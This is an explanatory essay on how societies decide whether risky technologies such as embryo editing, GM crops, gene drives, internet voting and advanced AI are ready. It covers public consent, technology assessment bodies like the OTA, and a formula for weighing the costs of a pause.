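In 2025, three companies were planning to edit embryos for pregnancy. Two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have closed because of money troubles and internal conflict, according to a WIRED report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. A founder of Manhattan Genomics has started another company, Origin Genomics, which has promised to work only in the United States. The third, Preventive, has considered doing research in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal, according to KQED.

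### The case for going ahead

Supporters begin with couples who can't have a healthy child who is genetically their own. Most people at risk of passing on a disease can already test embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and choose an unaffected one. But if both parents have two faulty copies of a gene, as two people with sickle cell disease do, every embryo will inherit the disease.

Such couples are rare. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that embryo editing could help with fewer than a dozen American births a year. The numbers are larger elsewhere, with perhaps 200 couples in India for the blood disease beta thalassaemia and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

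Many more couples produce only a few embryos, and all the healthy ones may fail. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would start with the couples who have no alternative and then extend editing to these patients if it proved safe. In practice, though, doctors would have to edit the embryos before they could test them, so they would also edit healthy ones.

Supporters also argue that the technique could be cheaper than treating patients. Gene therapy for a patient often costs millions of dollars because the editor has to reach the right organ. Editing one cell in a dish might cost a few thousand, and it could spare that person's descendants the disease too. A child who has the disease from birth may suffer irreversible damage before any treatment begins. If the technique becomes safe, delay harms families that have to wait for everyone else to agree.

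Some supporters of heritable editing want it for enhancement rather than disease prevention. Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that editing offered hardly any benefit over embryo testing for preventing disease, and that its only use was enhancement. He thought most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Experts doubt that editing would do much for intelligence, because it is influenced by many genes of small effect. Still, a public that agrees to editing to prevent sickle cell disease may be agreeing to something quite different from what the developers want to sell.

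Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society, thinks parents shouldn't decide individually whether to edit their children's genes, even if nobody forces them to do it. If some parents buy an advantage for their children, others may feel obliged to do the same. This is a serious reason for involving the public, but it applies much more strongly to enhancement than to a couple trying to spare their child a fatal disease.

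### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain has approved one heritable genetic change, mitochondrial donation, after asking the public about it. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children get from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe disease. To prevent this, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. The child gets about 0.1% of its DNA from the donor and the rest from the parents.

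In 2008, the UK Parliament gave ministers the power to allow mitochondrial donation, subject to another vote. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates fertility clinics, convened scientific reviews that reported in 2011, 2013, 2014 and 2016. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded in 2012 that the technique would be ethical if it proved safe and effective. The regulator then held workshops, open meetings and a patient focus group, surveyed about 1,000 people, and invited anyone to answer a questionnaire. The regulator reported general support for treatment under strict regulation.

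The government published draft regulations in 2014 and consulted again. Of roughly 1,850 replies, more opposed the change than supported it. Respondents had chosen to take part, some through organised campaigns, so the replies couldn't measure national opinion, but they did show ministers what the objections were and how strongly people held them.

In February 2015 the House of Commons voted for the regulations by 382 to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. The regulator waited for the fourth scientific review before it allowed treatment in December 2016. It licensed a clinic in Newcastle the following year, and a committee still has to approve each patient. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight births to seven women. All the babies were healthy at birth, with faulty mitochondrial DNA either undetectable or at levels unlikely to cause disease.

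Eight births are too few to rule out even fairly common harms, and only long follow-up will reveal those that appear later. The process was also slow for families who were waiting. But it dealt with one narrow use, produced a decision that legislators could have refused to make, and included further checks of the evidence after the vote. Opponents did not change their minds, and Parliament has not reversed the decision.

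### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Favourable scientific opinions did not settle the argument over genetically modified crops in Europe. A 1990 law required an environmental risk assessment and approval by European institutions before anyone could sell a new variety. The European Union's scientific advisers repeatedly found that the crops they assessed were safe. But the mad cow disease crisis had weakened trust in the food industry, and by the late 1990s majorities in several countries disapproved of genetically modified food and crops.

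In June 1999 twelve EU governments, enough to block approvals, announced that they would suspend authorisations of genetically modified organisms until there were stricter rules on risk assessment, labelling and tracing. New rules followed in 2001 and 2003, and approvals resumed in 2004. The EU's official position was that there had never been a moratorium. Herzog and Parson argue that this denial was one reason the pause did little to settle the dispute, because nobody had acknowledged it as time to clarify the risks. Opponents also distrusted the scientists assessing the risks, and many had objections unrelated to health, such as worries about large agricultural companies and whether regulators would stand up to them.

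The 1990 law made this worse because it let a country block an approved crop only by claiming a risk to health or the environment, which gave governments a reason to present every objection as a safety concern. More safety studies couldn't address the objection of a farmer who didn't want to depend on an American seed company. In 2015 the EU let countries refuse cultivation on other grounds, such as farming policy, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory. This separated the question of consent from the question of safety, but it also led to different rules on either side of a border.

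Labels responded to distrust more directly. They let shoppers refuse a product for their own reasons, but they couldn't help a farmer worried about pollen from a neighboring farm.

### Four meanings of consensus

Baylis has written that consensus requires more than a majority but not unanimity. Several standards fit that description, and they lead to different conclusions about whether the public consents to the same technology.

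| Test | Mitochondrial donation in Britain | Modified crops in the EU, 1999–2004 | Heritable genome editing today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority approves | Yes, in Parliament and apparently among the public | No, in several countries | Often for serious disease; not for enhancement |
| No strong minority keeps fighting | Largely met after the vote | Not met | Not met |
| Countries agree | Not met | Not met | Most countries with clear rules forbid it |
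| The procedure was fair | Largely met | Many opponents thought not | No comparable process has finished |

A majority is the easiest of these to measure. At the Berkeley meeting, Berry showed a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which majorities in all 20 countries surveyed approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease a baby would have at birth. Brian Armstrong, a cryptocurrency executive who later invested in Preventive, has cited similar figures. But Undark notes that in 16 of those countries, most people also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, even though developing such a treatment would require that research. Support also depended heavily on the purpose. In the typical country, only about 14% approved of using gene editing to make a baby more intelligent.

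A second test is whether opponents can live with the decision. Baylis mentions the Navajo practice of talking until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think their view worth pressing. Quakers similarly look for a shared direction without requiring every member to agree fully. The test was met in Britain, where the losing side mostly let the decision stand, but not in Europe, where protesters destroyed field trials and some governments blocked crops the EU had approved. It is hard to use in advance because nobody knows how the losers will behave until they have lost. It can also reward stubbornness, since a minority can prevent consensus by continuing to object.

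One reason to seek agreement between countries is that edited genes can cross borders with the people who carry them. But requiring it would have stopped mitochondrial donation in Britain. A European convention binding on 29 countries forbids heritable modification, and a 2014 survey of 39 countries found 25 with legal bans. Alta Charo, a lawyer who helped organise the 2018 summit, called a global consensus "simply impossible". In 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and colleagues proposed a five-year moratorium, summarised by BioEdge, after which each country could decide for itself. Before going ahead, a country would have to give public notice, discuss the plan internationally, and find a broad consensus at home for the specific use.

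Countries have a better reason to agree on enforcement. A child born in Mexico in April 2016 came from an embryo that a New York clinic had modified by mitochondrial replacement. The transfer took place in Mexico to avoid breaking American law. If one country allows such a clinic, bans elsewhere mainly add travel costs for patients.

The last possibility is that consensus lies in how people decide. Baylis thinks the process may matter most, and she quotes a women's peace camp whose members counted a decision as consensual if nobody felt misunderstood or denied a proper hearing. This is the most workable of the four possibilities because an assessor can check whether people had the relevant information, opponents took part, refusal was possible, and officials explained their decision. Britain did well on most of these. But the test would be poor by itself, because a majority could still impose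 a grave risk on everyone else after a thorough hearing.

### Public buy-in for superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement, launched in October 2025, brought the consent criterion into AI policy by requiring "strong public buy-in" as well as a scientific consensus. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, later counted more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group to sign an open letter on AI safety.

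Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objected to the conditions in a statement against building superintelligence more than to the prohibition itself. The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes him saying he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never be built. Ball couldn't see how existing research could continue in practice under the condition "until proven safe". He also feared the powerful global body that might be needed to enforce it.

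Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Zvi, who signed, thought the statement's purpose was to make opposition widely known rather than to set out a policy. Both are good defences of a petition, but they don't help an official who will one day have to decide whether the public has bought in.

"Buy-in" is also a weaker word than "consent", because it can mean that a sales campaign worked. Daniel Kokotajlo recalled hearing, when he worked at OpenAI, that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let it be built. A company with a large advertising budget could try to meet the second condition without making its system any safer. This is a reason to require the scientific condition too, and to look at how support was won as well as how much there is.

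One reader of Zvi's post asked whether any technology had ever met such criteria. Mitochondrial donation comes fairly close. But British legislators were considering a defined procedure for a small group of patients, whereas superintelligence has no agreed design and would affect everyone.

### What polls can and cannot show

The institute released a poll of about 2,000 American adults with the statement. In the poll, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo. The 64% included people who thought it should never be developed.

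Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that doesn't follow. The summary reproduced under *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) describes the status quo as "fast, unregulated development". People who didn't choose that option may have been undecided or wanted fast development with some rules.

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. Half were more concerned and 10% were more excited. That spring Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

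American opinion of AI was still negative in 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. This agreement across questions is better evidence than a striking result from any one question.

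Sampling error is a small part of the uncertainty. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a result of 64% from 2,000 people, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. A change of wording can easily move the result by more than that, and a larger sample won't correct it. People are likely to say yes if asked "Should companies wait until superhuman AI is proven safe?" but no if asked "Should a treatment for your illness wait until nobody fears the AI that designed it?" Gallup's question at least mentioned a downside, though few people would feel it directly.

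Sam Riedijk, who leads a Dutch project on public dialogue about gene editing, gives further reasons for caution. Her group reviewed ten years of studies of public opinion on editing embryos and found that participants were mostly white and highly educated. The studies often asked whether people approved of a use without asking why. Someone may approve of preventing "serious disease", for instance, but not count deafness as one.

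Polls are good at detecting widespread unease, showing which uses people distinguish between, and tracking change when the wording stays the same. They could show that a claim of strong public buy-in was false. They are much worse at showing that people have accepted a particular system, since most respondents have never had to think about what they would be accepting or giving up. An American poll also doesn't measure opinion in India or Kenya, where a superintelligent system would affect people too.

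### How citizens' juries differ

A citizens' jury is a small group, usually chosen by lot to reflect the population, whose members spend several days on one question. They hear and question witnesses with opposing views, discuss the evidence and write recommendations. Denmark's consensus conferences used a similar format. Unlike a poll, which estimates what people think now, a jury gives some idea of what they might think if they knew more and had to answer one another's objections.

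In 2022 a British jury considered whether the government should ever consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious genetic conditions. Its 21 members all had personal experience of such conditions, as patients or in their families. After four days, 17 said yes and 4 said no. The jurors knew a great deal about living with genetic disease, but their votes could not reliably predict how the country would vote. Even a random sample of 21 people would have a margin of error of nearly 20 points.

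The jurors' conditions and reasons are therefore more useful than the vote. A legislator can learn from them which safeguards would change people's minds and which objections would remain whatever the safety data showed. Riedijk's group avoids votes altogether because it wants people to explore their doubts without trying to win. That is a good way to learn what people value, but a government still has to make a decision.

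Organisers can bias a citizens' jury through the witnesses they invite or the question they set. A jury asked how to regulate embryo editing can't easily answer that nobody should do it. Running a jury properly costs far more per person than a poll, though some researchers are trying to use AI to include many more people. A government can also ignore the result. A jury works best when officials have promised in advance to respond to its recommendations and to give reasons for any they reject.

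### Who would get a veto

The strongest objection to consent tests is that they give a veto to people who know little about the subject, or to whoever organises best. Macintosh, in *Heritable genome editing and cognitive biases*, calls broad societal consensus the wrong standard because biases in how people think may lead them to reject something that would do a lot of good. The people who would benefit may also be few. Couples whose every embryo would inherit a disease will never be a large voting bloc, and an organised campaign group can outnumber them in any open consultation.

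European opponents kept genetically modified crops off the market for years despite favourable safety opinions. Any rule that required everyone's agreement would let the most determined objector block a technology.

A government can test for public consent without giving opponents a veto. The British government considered a consultation in which most replies were hostile, compared them with other evidence, and left the decision to a vote, which the opponents lost.

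Experts and companies can be biased too. The founders who quoted the Pew survey had money or reputations at stake, and Baylis suspects that some scientists dislike societal consensus because it would mean sharing their authority. Critics of the 1975 Asilomar conference made a similar complaint about biologists who set public policy in private. Specialists know far more than the public about how often an edit goes wrong, but not about whether a richer family should be able to buy its child an advantage.

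How much agreement a society requires should depend on who bears the risk. A patient who accepts an experimental drug mostly risks their own health, so strangers have a weak claim to stop them. Parents who edit an embryo expose their child and later generations to risk, which gives a legislature a stronger reason to set limits. Nobody can opt out of the risk from a system that might harm everyone, so asking only whether customers are willing to use it would leave out most of the people affected.

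## What technology assessment bodies do and what they have concluded

Legislators often have to decide about technologies that few of them understand. Technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects on society, is meant to inform such public decisions. The US Congress created the world's first office for it, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972. Until then, members had relied heavily on experts from the executive agencies, which were often asking for money for the technologies in question. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Representative Chuck Mosher's complaint that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

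A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office and appointed its director. The office could begin a study only at the request of a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board. Over 23 years it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995.

### How an assessment runs

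Princeton University's *The Assessment Process* describes the usual procedure of the Office of Technology Assessment, and the office's *SDI* (1988) shows how one study went. The study concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in orbit.

1. Someone in Congress asks. Staff normally checked that they had the resources and that interest was broad and bipartisan, and then the board decided. In this case Congress wrote the request into a spending law.
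2. The request sets the question. Congress wanted to know whether missile defence was feasible and could survive an attack by an enemy with similar technology. It specifically asked about software.
3. The office appoints an advisory panel with opposing views. This one included executives from defence contractors and David Parnas, a computer scientist who had resigned from one of the programme's own advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. The panel advised but did not have to agree, and the office alone was responsible for the conclusions.
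4. Staff collect evidence. They held one workshop on how the Soviet Union might respond and another on software.
5. Staff work through scenarios. They considered three phases of deployment between 1995 and 2015, on optimistic assumptions about American progress, and asked how Soviet countermeasures would affect each phase.
6. Outsiders review the draft, and the board authorises its release. The Defense Department also had to clear this report, and it withheld the last three chapters. The office delivered the secret version in August 1987 but could not publish the rest until May 1988.
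7. The report gives Congress options. There were five, including an early decision on deployment, a return to the more modest research of the past, and a delay until research had shown that the later phases would work.

The last step was often the weakest. Five staff members at the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed 18 of its reports for *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993). Eight contained little or no analysis of the options they listed. The most common ways of developing options were staff brainstorming and the "project director sitting and thinking".

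Forecasting is difficult even for a well-staffed team. *Assessing technological innovations* (Heyen, Friedewald and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1980s German study of solar energy whose researchers recorded their own doubts. Of their 137 critical notes, about a third concerned a lack of time or money, and another third a lack of data, methods or knowledge. Only 15% concerned the basic limits of prediction. A bigger budget would have helped with the first group and perhaps some of the second.

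### Why Congress stopped paying

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994 and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress itself. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, admitted that the office had "done a good job" but argued that it duplicated other agencies' work. He thought the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office, the National Academies or private contractors could take over.

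Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the accounting office employed auditors rather than scientists, and that the research service was busy answering members' requests. An attempt to save the Office of Technology Assessment's work by moving most of its money and analysts to the research service failed. The Office of Technology Assessment closed on 29 September 1995, according to its publication *The OTA Legacy*.

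The saving was about $22 million a year, a tiny part of the federal budget. Distrust probably mattered too, as some Republicans had accused the office of liberal bias since the late 1970s. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* points out that critics in 1995 were repeating concerns raised before the office existed.

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could revive the office by appropriating money and appointing a board. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024), from Harvard's Ash Center, discusses proposals for a successor.

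### Offices, lay panels and academies

The OTA was the model for several offices in Europe. Germany's parliament founded its own, known as TAB, in 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and members from all the parliamentary groups choose its subjects together. This joint choice makes it hard for a majority to use the office against the opposition, but it also gives each party some power to block questions it finds awkward.

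In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) took over part of the work. It began in 2002 with a trial study of using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, and had completed 16 assessments by 2019. That year it created a science and technology team with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140.

Denmark developed a very different method, the consensus conference. The Danish Board of Technology held its first in 1987, on genetic engineering in industry and farming. In the usual format, about 14 people with no special knowledge spend two weekends learning about the subject, writing questions and helping to choose the experts. They then question the experts in public over three or four days and write a report. The experts may correct its facts but not its opinions. Heyen and colleagues link Europe's fierce disputes over nuclear energy and genetic engineering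 to the wider move towards public participation.

Academies of science appoint committees of specialists. The sponsor and the academy agree on a written task, and the committee normally has to reach a consensus.

| | Who sets the question | Who writes the conclusions | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary office | Legislators | Professional staff | Findings and options |
| Consensus conference | Organisers choose the subject; lay people write the questions | The lay panel | Recommendations |
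| National academy | The sponsor and the academy | A committee of experts | Findings and recommendations |

Lay panels have been willing to reach verdicts. After the 1987 conference, the Danish parliament excluded genetic engineering of animals from a national research programme. A panel in 1989 opposed irradiating food, except for dried spices. But a panel of 14, like a citizens' jury, is too small to represent a whole country. The board also depended on political support. The government ended its public funding in 2011, though it survived as an independent foundation.

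### Why parliamentary offices avoid verdicts

Parliamentary offices rarely call a technology "premature", mainly because an office that works for both parties makes enemies whenever it takes a side. According to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*, the OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, tried to set a broad agenda of his own and lasted barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to answering requests from committees.

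Elected members also have a better claim than their staff to decide whether a technology is ready, because that depends on how much risk people should accept for a given benefit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* describes the office's role as giving legislators the information to make "value choices".

The office made recommendations more often than its reputation suggests. The 1993 review found explicit or implicit recommendations in seven of the 18 reports, which surprised the reviewers. Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* says the office made them only in its first assessment. The reviewers also found that the law had never forbidden recommendations, although many staff believed it did. Most of the congressional aides they consulted thought recommendations were risky for the office, but many accepted that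 it might have to make one if the evidence was overwhelming.

Bodies that assess medical treatments routinely reach verdicts, because health insurers have to decide whether to pay for a treatment. They compare each treatment's safety, effectiveness and cost with those of the alternatives. They mostly leave out ethical and social questions, so their verdicts are easier to reach but cover less of what people mean by readiness.

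### Missile defence software, 1988

In its missile defence study, the OTA reached a clear conclusion about the software without recommending what Congress should do. It judged that there was "a significant probability" that the system would "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone used it in a real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of performance and "significant" as "large enough to take seriously", without giving a number for the probability.

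The office judged the missile shield by whether anyone could show in advance that its software was dependable. Large systems such as the long-distance telephone network became dependable only after engineers corrected them over years of use. A missile shield could not be corrected this way, because its first full test would be a nuclear attack. The office also doubted that software engineering was improving fast enough to change this in the foreseeable future.

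Officials running the programme replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They pointed out that the military had deployed other systems without testing them completely, including the Minuteman missile and the Navy's AEGIS ship defences. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* listed the office's conclusion among the critics' "incorrect assertions".

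The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* stated the verdict more strongly, reporting that the system "likely would" fail catastrophically. A probability worth taking seriously could be 20%, which would be alarming in a nuclear war but would not make failure likely.

Nobody has tested the prediction, because the United States did not build the system. Four years after the prediction, the programme's director was still defending its funding in *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget* (Cooper, 1992). The Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993 and concentrated on ground-based defences against shorter-range missiles. Since 2004 the country has had a small ground-based system meant to stop a few long-range missiles, a much easier task than stopping a Soviet attack. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a new national shield, including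 interceptors in space. Software engineering has improved greatly since 1988, but it is still impossible to rehearse a full nuclear attack against a real enemy's countermeasures.

### Gene drives, 2016

A gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it, rather than about half, as with an ordinary gene. Scientists could use one to spread a gene that stops mosquitoes from carrying malaria. The US National Institutes of Health and its foundation asked the National Academies to advise on how to use gene drives responsibly, with support from the Gates Foundation and a military research agency.

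The National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) concluded that there was "insufficient evidence available at this time" to support releasing gene-drive modified organisms into the environment. The press release had a blunter title, *Gene-Drive Modified Organisms Are Not Ready to Be Released Into Environment* (2016).

The committee used all three of the usual criteria:

- On hazard, it found large gaps in knowledge about effects on other species, and noted that nobody had yet completed an ecological risk assessment for any gene-drive organism.
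- On preparedness, it found that three American agencies had unclear and overlapping authority, and that many countries where trials might happen lacked the capacity to regulate them.
- On consent, it wanted the communities affected to take part in decisions from the beginning.

The committee concluded "not yet", but it supported laboratory research and "highly controlled field trials". It recommended testing in phases, with a checkpoint before each new phase. Before any release, people would need reasonable assurance that someone had studied the possible harms and that the benefits outweighed them. It did not specify how much assurance would be reasonable.

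Some readers therefore took the report as permission. Offord's *National Academies Recommend Field Trials for Gene Drives* reported the same findings under a headline almost opposite to the one on the academies' press release. Both headlines were accurate, but a field trial is harder to separate from a release for a gene drive than for a crop.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a perfect gene drive does no harm to the animals that carry it, and it starts in a share *q* of the gene copies in a population that mates at random. Only animals with two ordinary copies pass on an ordinary one, so the ordinary share is squared in each generation. After *n* generations it is:

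ordinary share = (1 − *q*)^(2ⁿ)

Starting from 1%, the drive would reach about 92% after eight generations and 99% after nine. Real drives would spread less efficiently, since some copies fail and animals can evolve resistance. The committee also warned against relying on a second gene drive to reverse the first, because the second might not undo the ecological damage.

In 2018 the parties to the UN biodiversity treaty declined to adopt a moratorium on gene drives. They agreed instead on conditions much like the committee's, including case-by-case risk assessment and, where appropriate, the consent of local communities. Target Malaria, a research group working towards field trials in Burkina Faso, began by releasing modified mosquitoes without a gene drive. The government suspended the project in August 2025, after opposition from campaigners. By then nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito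 anywhere, so the committee's verdict had held for nine years. But malaria was still killing about 600,000 people a year, and nobody knows how many lives an earlier release would have saved.

### Returning ballots over the internet, 2018

*Securing the Vote*, published by the National Academies in 2018 after Russian interference in the 2016 American election, contains the clearest verdict of the three. It recommended that nobody return marked ballots over the internet, including by fax or email, "at the present time". It also recommended against internet voting in future elections until "very robust guarantees of security and verifiability" were in place.

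Fraud is harder to correct in online voting than in online banking. A bank knows who made each transaction, so it can find a fraudulent payment and reverse it. A secret ballot breaks the link between the voter and the vote, so officials have no similar way to find and correct a changed vote. Malicious software on a voter's phone could change the vote before it was sent. Attackers could also flood the system with traffic so that people couldn't vote in time.

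The committee thought blockchains, which are shared records designed to be unalterable, did little to help, since they would preserve a vote that malware had already changed. It was more hopeful about "end-to-end verifiable" voting, which uses cryptography to let voters check that the system has recorded and counted their votes. It considered this necessary but not sufficient, and recommended trying it first with paper ballots.

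This is a fairly good condition for lifting the restriction. It identifies what has to improve and clearly keeps internet voting out until the guarantees exist. But "very robust" isn't a threshold, and the recommendation doesn't name anyone to decide whether a new system is robust enough.

In November 2025 the Mobile Voting Foundation, which promotes voting by phone, released software called VoteSecure and announced that secure mobile voting was "within reach". Two months later 21 computer scientists replied in Princeton CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026). They argued that one attacker could still change a very large number of votes, that too few voters would use the checking software, and that a voter who detected tampering could not prove it to officials. Responding to earlier criticism, the developers disagreed with their critics about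 what is achievable when people vote unsupervised.

Free Speech For People (2026), a campaign group, said in July that VoteSecure was a protocol for use inside a voting app, not a working voting system. In testimony to Maryland legislators the same year, Coles opposed electronic ballot return, saying that its risks outweighed any benefits "at this time".

The 2026 statement is good evidence that the experts have not changed their minds, but it isn't an independent test of the 2018 conclusion, because the cryptographer Ronald Rivest served on the 2018 committee and signed the later statement.

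Estonia is the obvious counterexample, since more than half of its voters cast their ballots online in the 2023 parliamentary election. It issues its citizens digital identity cards, which the United States does not, so part of the difference is preparedness. But the cards don't remove the risk of malware on a voter's own computer, and in 2017 a security flaw affected more than 750,000 of the cards themselves. Estonia's experience shows that a country can run online elections for years without a known disaster, but it can't rule out undetected changes to votes, which are the critics' main concern.

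### Assessments of advanced AI

Major assessments of AI in 2025 and 2026 offered evidence and options but did not judge whether society was ready. In April 2025 the GAO published a study of how generative AI affects people and the environment. The GAO described risks such as unsafe systems and lack of accountability, but found it hard to make definite statements because the technology was changing quickly and developers did not disclose important technical details. Its options for policymakers included better reporting of energy and water use, wider use of existing frameworks for managing AI risks, and keeping current policy.

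The National Academies came closer to a hazard test in a March 2025 study of AI and biology. The committee concluded that existing AI tools could help design molecules such as toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch. In September, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the genomes produced working viruses. This didn't directly contradict the committee, because the scientists had used a known virus as a template and the viruses do not infect people. But it showed how quickly an assessment based on current capabilities can go out of date.

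The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned from a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026. It summarises the science and deliberately makes no policy recommendations, leaving those decisions to governments. It describes an "evidence dilemma", close to Collingridge's dilemma, in which acting early may prove unnecessary, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed.

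None of these studies set conditions that society should meet before companies build or release more capable AI, perhaps partly because the subject is too broad for the method. The verdicts on missile defence, gene drives and voting each concerned a particular use with an obvious way to fail. An assessment body could apply the same approach to a narrower question, such as whether an AI system should prescribe medicines without a doctor.

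### Too slow, biased or ignored?

A full OTA assessment took about two years on average, according to the 1993 review. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that reports often arrived well after Congress had decided. Defenders reply that staff also gave briefings and testimony while a study was under way, and that Congress sometimes used a report years later. The 1993 reviewers knew of several laws that showed the influence of OTA work from about five years earlier. They also found that experienced project directors could produce good reports quickly if they already knew the subject. That suggests an assessment body should keep permanent specialists in fast-moving fields, though even they would struggle if a technology changed substantially every few months.

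The criticism about bias is harder to answer because whoever sets the question influences the result. Richard Sclove, a longtime advocate of public participation, argued that the office gave a misleading impression of objectivity by hiding the value judgements in how it framed its studies. The 1993 review supports this criticism in part. It found lapses of objectivity in seven of the 18 reports, and only a few reports included options for less federal intervention. The office's defenders point to its bipartisan board, its mixed advisory panels and the nearly 5,000 outsiders who took part in its work each year. These protections could catch a one-sided answer, but they were less useful against a narrow question that both parties accepted. Danish lay panels had an advantage here because they wrote their own questions.

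The third complaint is that nobody reads the reports. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser passed on colleagues' accusations that most of the reports ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust". The Federation of American Scientists' *Technology Assessment and Congress* says in reply that the office influenced many pieces of legislation. Both may be true, since a few reports could have been influential while hundreds of others were forgotten.

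A widely known verdict can also have little effect. Despite the 2018 recommendation, about thirty American states still let some military and overseas voters return their ballots by email, fax or website. Those voters may have no other practical way to vote on time, and the committee could not make the states stop.

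## When waiting is worth its cost, and release in stages

A technology can fail one of the usual tests of readiness and still be worth releasing, because waiting has downsides too. A simple calculation shows what a pause has to achieve to outweigh them.

### A formula for waiting

Suppose a technology is either dangerous or safe, and nobody yet knows which. An authority can allow it now, or it can wait for a while and then allow it unless something has turned up that seems to justify stopping it. The calculation needs seven numbers:

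- *p*, the chance that the technology is dangerous;
- *L*, the loss if people release a dangerous one;
- *V*, the value of a safe one;
- *c*, the cost of the delay;
- *q*, the chance that waiting exposes a real danger;
- *r*, the share of the remaining loss that preparation removes;
- *f*, the chance that the authority wrongly stops a safe technology.

The expected value of releasing the technology now is:

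release now = (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*

If the authority waits, a safe technology gets through with probability 1 − *f*. A dangerous one gets through with probability 1 − *q*, and preparation then reduces the loss to (1 − *r*)*L*. Society pays for the delay in every case:

wait = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*V* − *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)*L* − *c*

Since 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) equals *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*, subtracting the first line from the second shows that waiting pays when:

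*pL*[*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*] − (1 − *p*)*fV* > *c*

The first term is the harm that waiting prevents, and the second is the value that false alarms destroy.

If *p* = 0.02, *L* = 1,000, *V* = 100, *q* = 0.3, *r* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.05, waiting prevents 20 × 0.44 = 8.8 in harm and loses 0.98 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.9 to false alarms. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay itself loses less than 3.9. If *f* were 0.09, waiting would not be worthwhile even if the delay itself caused no loss.

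The answer is also sensitive to *p*. With the other numbers unchanged, an expert who puts the chance of danger at 1% gets −0.55 and should release the technology at once, while one who puts it at 4% gets 12.8 and should be willing to give up quite a lot to wait.

If *q* and *r* are both zero, the left side becomes −(1 − *p*)*fV*, which is never positive. A pause in which nobody learns or builds anything has no value, however dangerous the technology is, because people face the same danger when the pause ends.

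Only what the pause adds should count towards *q* and *r*. If a government could train inspectors just as well without a pause, the training is no reason to pause. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should build up their capacity to deal with advanced AI now, to keep their options open. Governments could do much of that work while companies continue to develop the technology.

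### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the authority controls whether people get the technology. If a rival releases it anyway, finding the danger doesn't prevent the loss, and the pause may give the market to someone less careful.

It also assumes that people agree on *V* and *L*. A couple who can't otherwise have a healthy child of their own will value embryo editing very differently from someone who thinks it wrong, and research during a pause won't resolve that disagreement.

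Some losses can't sensibly be given a value. If *L* is infinite, as some people would say of human extinction, any delay with the slightest chance of helping is justified, whatever its drawbacks. Sunstein's objection to strong precaution applies here, because the delay might also increase some other risk of extinction. Leaving such a loss out of the calculation is no better, because that treats it as zero.

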